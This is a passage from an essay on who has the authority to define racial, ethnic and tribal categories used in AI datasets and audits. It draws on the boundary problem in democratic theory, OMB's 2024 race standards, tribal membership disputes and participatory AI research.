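Contreras reports that civil rights advocates make the same objection to the census plan. They worry that using records would give the government more power to decide people's race. The Bureau already combines government and other records to assign race when it works with administrative data, but it has not said whether those assignments would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, the census would partly return to assigning people's race for them, as enumerators did before households began filling in their own forms.

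### Benthall and Haynes's way out

Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue in *Racial Categories in Machine Learning* that designers who use racial categories help keep a system of unequal statuses in place, but that designers who ignore the categories stop measuring the inequality and so preserve it.

Benthall and Haynes propose identifying groups from patterns of segregation. Before correcting a system for unfairness, designers would run an algorithm that finds groups in data on how people are separated, such as where they live and whom they associate with. They would then make the system treat the resulting groups fairly. The groups could change as society changed, and designers would not have to write "Black" into the software as a permanent status.

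The proposal has an advantage over removing labels because it targets something that causes inequality. It also suits decisions tied to place, like where to put a clinic. But it can miss discrimination, as the lending example shows. If the algorithm finds Northside and Southside, with approval rates of 56% and 74%, an auditor would see 18 points of the 30-point gap. If both neighbourhoods were half Black and half White, both would have an approval rate of 65% and the auditor would see no gap, although the lender would be discriminating exactly as before.

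Richer data on friendships or schools might separate the groups better. In a heavily segregated city, though, the new groups would often match race closely enough that people would start calling them by the old names. A Black family in a mostly White suburb could still be put in the wrong group, and collecting data on everyone's friends is more intrusive than asking people their race, which they can decline to answer. The approach is worth using alongside self-reported race to find divisions that the official list misses, but not as a replacement for it.

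### A model trained on individuals without labels

Suppose a developer collects ratings from 2,000 people and records a random number for each person instead of a demographic profile. The model learns each person's preferences from their ratings, perhaps by clustering people with similar preferences. Training on these ratings can't teach the model to present a stereotype as "the Black view" of a question, because the ratings aren't labeled by race. A leak would also reveal less about the people who gave them.

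A model can respond to race even if its developer records no racial labels. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to recommend convicting them in hypothetical criminal cases. Those models are now old, but newer ones have at least as much text from which to learn the same association. Without labels, a developer would have trouble finding out whether a model had learned it.

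The developer also can't check who took part. If a people makes up 5% of the population, about 100 of the 2,000 raters should belong to it. If only 20 do, because the recruiter advertised in the wrong places, the dataset looks the same. Weighting every rater equally then gives that people a fifth of the influence its share of the population would justify.

Abstaining therefore makes more sense for training than for audits. For an audit, the developer could ask a separate, voluntary sample of users to describe their identity in their own words, then store the answers apart from the model and its users' accounts. The sample has to be large. If a group is 2% of users, 5,000 volunteers would include about 100 of its members, and a satisfaction rate of 80% among them would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

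Some people will decline to answer. If those with the most reason to fear being on a list decline most often, the developer will learn least about them.

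## Who has the authority to define a group

An auditor who asks volunteers to describe their identity in their own words still has to decide which answers to group together. Governments, individuals, communities and AI developers all claim some right to make that decision. Even a vote among the people concerned, which may seem fairer, requires someone to decide first who counts as concerned.

### The boundary problem

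The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A collective decision is democratic only if the right people take part in it.
2. Deciding who the right people are is itself a collective decision.
3. That decision is also democratic only if the right people take part, so someone has to identify them beforehand.
4. Every vote on membership therefore depends on an earlier decision, and the one that started the series can't have been a democratic vote.

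Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of a referendum on whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. A unionist would accept a vote held there or across the United Kingdom. An Irish nationalist would reject the result, even if both are sincere democrats, because they disagree about the border that defines the electorate.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted that every people may define itself as it likes. In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Song (2012) repeats Robert Dahl's reply that Britain would then have been a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Song argues that democracy includes values such as equality as well as procedures, and that these values rule out some electorates. That answers Schumpeter, but we can't tell from equality alone whether Northern Ireland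 should vote by itself.

Arrhenius rejects the second premise because whom a decision affects depends on its consequences and on people's interests, so a vote can't make the answer true or false. He seems right about that. But when people disagree about who is affected, somebody has to act on one view, and those who disagree with it can reasonably ask what entitles that person to choose.

The same difficulty arises with a taxonomy. Suppose group X has 60 people and group Y has 40, with 30 in subgroup Y1 and 10 in subgroup Y2. All 100 vote on whether Y2 should have its own category, and 15 people in X, 12 in Y1 and 9 in Y2 are in favour.

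| Who votes | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36 of 100 (36%) | Y2 stays inside Y |
| Y | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | Y2 gets a category |
| Y1 only | 12 of 30 (40%) | Y2 stays inside Y |
| Y2 only | 9 of 10 (90%) | Y2 gets a category |

Letting only Y2 vote already treats Y2 as a group, which is what the vote was meant to decide. A vote on the Middle Eastern or North African category would have had the same problem. The voters could have been all Americans, everyone the government then counted as White, or people with origins in the region. The last option requires deciding whether Armenians and Somalis belong.

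The boundary problem is less severe for a taxonomy than for an election, unless a law or product uses only one taxonomy. An election needs a single list of voters, but a dataset can hold several taxonomies at once, and researchers can compare the results.

### Three answers and their costs

Many theorists would include everyone a decision affects. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular if it means the people actually affected, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. He therefore included, in words Song quotes, "anyone who might possibly be affected by any possible outcome", which gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly every decision.

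Song objects that such a large electorate would lack the solidarity democracy needs, because people have to listen to each other and sometimes give way, expecting others to do the same next time. Limiting the vote to people with the most at stake doesn't help much, since a different set of people would qualify for each decision. Arrhenius replies that the principle is an ideal for judging procedures, and that an ideal can be correct even if nobody can apply it exactly. Used that way, it gives a developer a reason to consult Somali Americans about how a model classifies them, but it doesn't determine how much their view should count against everyone else's.

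Song would rely on existing states because a state can protect equal rights, and its citizens already have some solidarity and know who represents them. Arrhenius objects with a case in which the US government plans a nuclear test and lets its citizens choose the site. The fallout would kill Americans if the test took place in Nevada, and Mexicans if it took place near the border. Americans vote for the border, and if only citizens count, the decision is perfectly democratic. The same problem arises, with less at stake, when an American company sorts Malaysian users by a list that only Americans could influence.

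A more modest answer is to treat every boundary as provisional. Rainer Bauböck's *Democratic inclusion* describes theorists who use democratic principles to challenge an exclusion but don't claim that those principles determine where the new boundary should be. Ochoa Espejo's *The Time of Popular Sovereignty* (2011) similarly treats a democratic people as an ongoing process. The drawback is that the people inside the current boundary usually control its revision. Ahlhaus's *Democratic Innovations and the Boundary Problem* discusses an institutional approach, a "boundary assembly", but someone would have to choose its members too.

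Provisional boundaries work better for taxonomies than for states, because redrawing a border can deprive people of their homes or citizenship, while a developer can usually relabel a dataset if it has kept detailed answers. How much this difference matters depends on who controls the revision.

### The state: how OMB reached its 2024 decision

Few institutions other than governments have the resources to test a question on more than a million households and then require hundreds of forms to use the result. The review that produced the 2024 version of Directive 15 is a good example, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a detailed account of it.

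In June 2022 OMB set up a working group of career civil servants from 35 agencies. The group relied heavily on the Census Bureau's 2015 test, which covered 1.2 million housing units. It published proposals in January 2023, and the public had three months to comment. OMB and the group received over 20,000 comments and scheduled 94 half-hour listening sessions. About 3,350 people joined three online town halls, and just over 200 spoke. OMB also consulted tribal leaders and members. The working group then sent its recommendations to OMB, which made the final decision.

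Most commenters agreed with the main proposals, so those decisions show little about how much influence the public had. The smaller disputes show more:

- Organisations working with Central Asians asked for the region to appear in the definition of "Asian", and OMB added it.
- Commenters wanted the categories in alphabetical order. The working group thought the evidence too thin, and some members worried that people skimming the list would see "American Indian" first and tick it to mean "American". OMB left the order to each agency.
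- Most people who commented on the subject leaned toward a ban on collecting one person's race from someone else. OMB still allows it where people can't answer for themselves.
- Some people asked for a "prefer not to respond" box. OMB kept its rule against one, although answering is voluntary with very few exceptions.

Federal agencies also had visible influence. The working group had recommended that they comply within four years, but after hearing from them, OMB gave them five. Agencies had also persuaded the working group to let them choose their own detailed categories, but OMB instead imposed a common list because it wanted comparable data.

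OMB was right not to treat the comments as votes, because the commenters chose to take part and a well-organised campaign could have outnumbered a small group that had a better argument. But this left the final decision with one White House office, which a new administration can direct differently.

In 2025, OMB began reviewing both the new categories and the process that had produced them. Project 2025, a policy agenda from the conservative Heritage Foundation, had called for such a review because of concerns that the data could serve progressive aims, according to NHPR. Denice Ross, who oversaw the revision as US chief data scientist, told Talking Points Memo that its methods would "survive any review". She may be right, but an administration can still choose not to use the result. After the Census Bureau dropped the new question from its 2027 survey, a census network submitted comments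 for 29 organisations arguing that the research supported using it, according to DC Sociological Society's *Update on ACS and PRCS implementation of race/ethnicity reporting standards* (2026). The Bureau has not restored the question.

OMB's authority is also limited to federal data. OMB chose the categories to make government statistics consistent, and neither the working group nor the public considered whose opinions a chatbot should express. A developer who adopts the list gets well-tested wording, but can't claim that the public approved this use of it.

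### Individuals: what self-identification settles

Self-identification lets people decide which group they belong to. They usually know more about their family and loyalties than an official does, and they have to live with the label. Self-identification also spares them the kind of inspection that apartheid officials carried out. For data about opinions, no one else has a better right to decide which of the available categories a person belongs to.

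Self-identification doesn't settle which categories exist. Other people write the list of categories and interpret any answer outside it. The Census Bureau uses a code list that gives every written answer a number and a place in the official categories. If a woman writes "Sudanese," the code list determines whether the published figures count her as Black or as Middle Eastern or North African. The Bureau has asked for public comment on changes to the code list, which may affect how some people are classified more than the boxes on the form do.

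One member of a household often fills in the form for everyone, so people don't always choose their own category. Where self-report isn't possible, OMB allows an answer from someone who knows the person, a match with existing records, or an observer's judgment. It requires statistical surveys to disclose which method they used. A developer who buys survey data should check this disclosure, because a respondent recorded as "Asian" may have been classified by a flatmate.

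Identifying with a group also doesn't make someone a member of an organisation with its own membership rules. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of people identifying as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race, rose from 5.2 million to 9.7 million. As with the rise in the multiracial population, part of the increase came from changes in how the Bureau coded written answers. The total is far larger than the number of people enrolled in federally recognised tribes. The federal category doesn't measure enrolment, so a person's census classification and tribal enrolment status can differ without either being wrong.

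### Communities: the case of Julia Martinez

Santa Clara Pueblo is a self-governing Native community in New Mexico. A rule it adopted in 1939 gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man. Their children grew up in the Pueblo and spoke its language, Tewa, but they couldn't vote there or inherit their mother's home.

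Martinez and one of her daughters sued under a federal law that requires tribes to give people equal protection. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the law did not allow them to bring this kind of case against the tribe in federal court, without deciding whether the rule was fair. It also described control over membership as central to a tribe's existence as a political community.

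The argument for tribal control is strong. If a government could decide who belongs to a people, it could recognize fewer members and then reduce what it owes that people. Outsiders may also misunderstand kinship, or treat a tie as ancestral when the community regards it as political.

But Martinez accepted that the Pueblo should govern itself. She wanted it to treat her children as it treated the children of men in the same position. The rule also kept those children from voting to change it, so leaving the decision to "the community" meant letting existing members control the boundary, as in Whelan's problem.

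The Cherokee Nation had a similar dispute over the citizenship of descendants of people whom Cherokees had enslaved. In 2007 about three quarters of those voting approved a constitutional amendment that would have taken citizenship from some 2,800 of them. A federal judge ruled in 2017 that an 1866 treaty guaranteed their rights, and the Nation accepted the decision. The descendants succeeded because they had an earlier promise that courts could enforce, which few minorities within a minority have.

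A developer who wants a model to reflect a tribe's views could ask the tribal government or survey enrolled members, and the results might differ. The government can state an official position. A survey can show how many members disagree with that position, but it would miss Martinez's children, who were not enrolled. Surveying everyone who identifies with the tribe would include them, along with people who have little connection to it. The developer should state on the model's label whose views were collected, for example "enrolled members of Santa Clara Pueblo" or "people who report Santa Clara ancestry".

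The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, extend communities' claims to authority from their membership to the data about them. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, an Indigenous people should be able to influence how researchers collect, label and use data about it, even when each person in the dataset has consented. A people might object to a model that generates statements in its name, or ask a developer not to group it with neighbouring peoples.

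Principles that recognise a people's collective authority fill a gap left by individual consent. A thousand people may each agree to share their answers without agreeing that a company may publish "the view" of their nation. But someone has to enforce the principles, and they don't specify who exercises a people's authority when its leaders disagree or it has no recognised government. They can also conflict with self-identification, as when a member wants to contribute under a label that the leadership rejects.

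Outside Indigenous nations, most groups in pluralistic AI have nobody with that kind of authority. No council keeps a roll of Arab Americans, widows or people under 30. Advocacy organisations can explain what a category hides and often know more about it than developers do, but their members may differ from people who never join. Even a tribe that controls its own roll doesn't control the federal count. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* warns that dropping those questions, as proposed in 2026, would harm Native American rights and funding.

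### Researchers and laboratories: control without a mandate

In practice, the people who build datasets and models make most of the decisions about groups. They have relevant expertise. A statistician can tell a community that 30 respondents are too few for a reliable estimate, or that merging two categories would reverse a result. But this expertise can't determine whether a difference between two peoples matters enough to record.

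*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) summarises *Plurality of value pluralism and AI value alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) as saying that aligning AI with plural values requires choices about criteria, origins, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. A developer using survey data has to decide what makes a view count, whose views to collect, how to record them and how to combine them. Technical skill helps most with measurement and with predicting the effects of aggregation, but it gives the developer no special authority to decide whose views to collect or what would make the result legitimate.

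Mushkani also draws on Ovadya and colleagues (2025), who distinguish levels of democratic control over AI. At the lowest, people give advice. At higher levels, their decisions bind the organisation, or they can start a process themselves. At the highest, they control metagovernance, the rules about how decisions are made and who makes them.

By this measure, the 20,000 comments OMB received were advice. So were the answers in OpenAI's 2025 survey, since the company chose which passages of its Model Spec to change. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had more influence, because they proposed rules and voted on them. But they had no vote on how to match the sample to the population or how to score agreement between the two clusters, which the researchers had already decided.

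The vote on Y2 shows that giving participants more control isn't always better. If a company let all its users make binding decisions about categories, most of the people deciding whether to separate Somali Americans from other Black Americans would belong to neither group. Participants could correct this if they controlled the rules, but someone would still have to choose the first participants.

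How much authority a researcher needs to define a group depends on how the definition will be used. A team comparing two training methods can choose convenient groups if it explains them, because other teams can choose differently. A company whose product answers millions of users on behalf of a people has a much weaker case for deciding alone. Dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot, but people represented in simulated surveys may never learn that the company has classified them.

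### Plural answers without a say over the categories

Mushkani calls the underlying problem "ontological flattening". An ontology here is a system's working assumptions about what exists and what counts as evidence, such as the assumption that a street is either "inclusive" or not. Flattening occurs when four conditions hold:

1. The meaning of a concept is contested or depends on context.
2. The system fixes it as one category, measure or target.
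3. Disagreement and uncertainty disappear from the record or become noise.
4. The people affected have no real way to challenge or revise the choice.

Every dataset simplifies, and Mushkani accepts a simplification if its makers limit its use, explain it, keep a record of dissent and let affected people seek changes.

The paper separates outcome pluralism, in which a system gives varied answers, responds to different perspectives or matches a population's spread of opinion, from procedural pluralism, in which the people affected have authority over categories, evidence, aggregation and revision. All three of Sorensen and colleagues' kinds of pluralism concern outcomes. A model could present Malay, Chinese, Indian and "Other" views with perfect accuracy and still give Sabah's indigenous peoples no way to object to being classed as "Other".

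Mushkani illustrates this with three projects on cities, all from Mushkani's own earlier research. In one, 30 community organisations spent two years helping to train an image generator to design public spaces. The participants produced 634 concepts, narrowed in workshops to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. They then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. People preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse, though many comparisons remained neutral. But training used majority votes to reduce judgments on several criteria to a single preference for one image. A neutral answer might have meant that an image was safer but less welcoming, which a single preference can't express.

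Another project trained a model to predict how inclusive streets are, using twelve people's ratings of 60 locations, and applied it to about 45,000 street images. The participants had linked inclusivity partly to acceptance and belonging, which photographs hardly show, so the model may have learned to recognise attractive streets instead. Mushkani also does not treat the reported accuracy as proof that the model works elsewhere, because images from the same street could have appeared in both the training and test data.

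The remaining project tested seven models on 100 urban scenes that 12 people had labelled on 30 dimensions. On some dimensions, the labellers agreed less than chance would predict. A model can't be right or wrong on those dimensions in the ordinary sense, because there is no stable human answer to match.

These cases are good evidence that a participatory project can lose information at identifiable steps. They don't show how often this happens or whether it harmed anyone. Mushkani chose the cases for their relevance and did not reanalyse their data. None of the cases included a test of whether giving residents authority over the categories would have produced a better system. They also concern concepts like "safe", so applying the argument to ethnic or religious categories is an extension, though a natural one.

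The 11 interviews provide less support. Seven were with experts in law, ethics and AI, and four concerned the paper's proposed method for auditing how a system's makers share authority. Mushkani used the interviews to refine definitions and reports no quotations or counts. The interviews can't show what residents want or how many of the experts agreed. Mushkani says nobody has yet validated the audit method.

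The four conditions are still useful for comparing taxonomies. The 1997 federal standard met at least the first three for Lebanese Americans, since it counted them as White and their disagreement was barely visible in the published totals. They could lobby for a change, but getting one took decades. The 2024 process did better because OMB explained its decisions, recorded objections and listed questions for further research, though it gave nobody a right of appeal.

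### Procedures for revising a taxonomy

Publishing the reason for each category takes little more than staff time. OMB explained that it chose its detailed groups by size, so readers could see what that choice favoured. Readers could also see that Zhao and colleagues' reason for their 13 groups, the need for large groups, didn't explain why they left out age. Mushkani rightly warns that publishing a reason doesn't give anyone the power to change the decision. But without a stated reason, people who object have to guess what evidence would matter.

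Letting people choose several groups and write in their own answers has been tried the longest. Americans have been able to choose more than one race in the census since 2000, which made the data represent mixed families more accurately but also made it harder to use. Some commenters on the 2024 revision worried that agencies would put everyone with several answers into one "multiple" category, which would again hide the differences between people with very different backgrounds. A developer can avoid this by counting each person in every group they chose, as long as nobody adds the group totals together as if no one belonged to more than one group.

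Written answers preserve more detail, as the PRISM dataset shows, but someone has to sort them into categories, which proved hard in India's 2011 caste survey. AI could now do much of this sorting cheaply, though people should be able to check how it classified them. An unusual answer can also reveal who gave it. Pew removes written answers from its public files, but a developer could instead let approved researchers use them under supervision.

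Rerunning results under rival taxonomies is the most useful addition for AI developers, because it doesn't require them to agree on one list of groups. In the earlier example with groups X and Y, support for option A under equal weights ranged from 46.7% to 60%, depending on which group, if any, was split. Publishing the full range would show how much the result depended on the grouping.

Researchers have tried parts of this. Wu, Chen and colleagues varied the attributes and the weights, but did not ask the people in the groups to suggest alternatives. No team can test every taxonomy, since even the seven federal categories can be merged in 877 ways, counting the unmerged list. Three or four would be reasonable, including one that people outside the laboratory proposed. The team should choose them before seeing the results, so that it can't pick whichever taxonomy makes the model look best.

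Recalculating an audit takes minutes if the data include detailed answers. Retraining takes longer, since four taxonomies may require four training runs. That is feasible for small models, and a company with a very large model could test the taxonomies on a small one first.

Letting people appeal a category is different from letting them correct their own entry. Apartheid boards heard appeals from people who wanted to be classified as a different race, but people couldn't ask them to abolish the races. Dervo Sejdić and Jakob Finci challenged a category's consequences and won in 2009, but Bosnia's constitution still excluded "Others" in 2026. Julia Martinez couldn't get a federal ruling on whether her tribe's rule was fair. These cases suggest that an appeal needs both a body that can hear it and someone who must act on the result.

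Mushkani's proposals include a named decision-maker who has to respond to objections and, in some cases, a right to pause a release. In the three urban projects, the evidence on who controlled later revision and use was incomplete, so the method remains largely untested for AI.

Handling appeals could also be expensive. If a company received 20,000 objections, about the number of comments OMB received, and spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half for one full-time employee. AI could group similar objections, but a person with authority should be accountable for the decision. Taking part also takes up communities' time, and Mushkani recommends paying them and limiting what organisations ask of them. Organised groups would probably appeal more often than isolated people, so the number of appeals shouldn't decide the outcome.

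Scheduled reviews keep a taxonomy from lasting merely because nobody reconsidered it. OMB revised its 1977 standard after 20 years, then waited another 27 to revise it again. In 2024 it committed to a review every ten years, with public input, and announced a permanent committee of agencies to do research between reviews. The first scheduled review hasn't happened yet, so it isn't known whether the committee will make revision easier.

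Each revision interrupts comparisons over time and takes years to appear in the data. After the 1997 revision, OMB gave most federal programmes until January 2003 to comply. The deadline for the 2024 revision is September 2029, five and a half years after the decision. If OMB added a category in 2034 and allowed another five years, some agencies wouldn't use it until 2039. AI developers can move faster, for example by reviewing their groups whenever they collect new preference data. They would still need to keep the old labels to measure progress.

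OMB may start a review at any time, and a review can also remove a category that people fought for. A developer or government could require the same evidence for removing a category as for adding one, including a test with the people who would lose that category.
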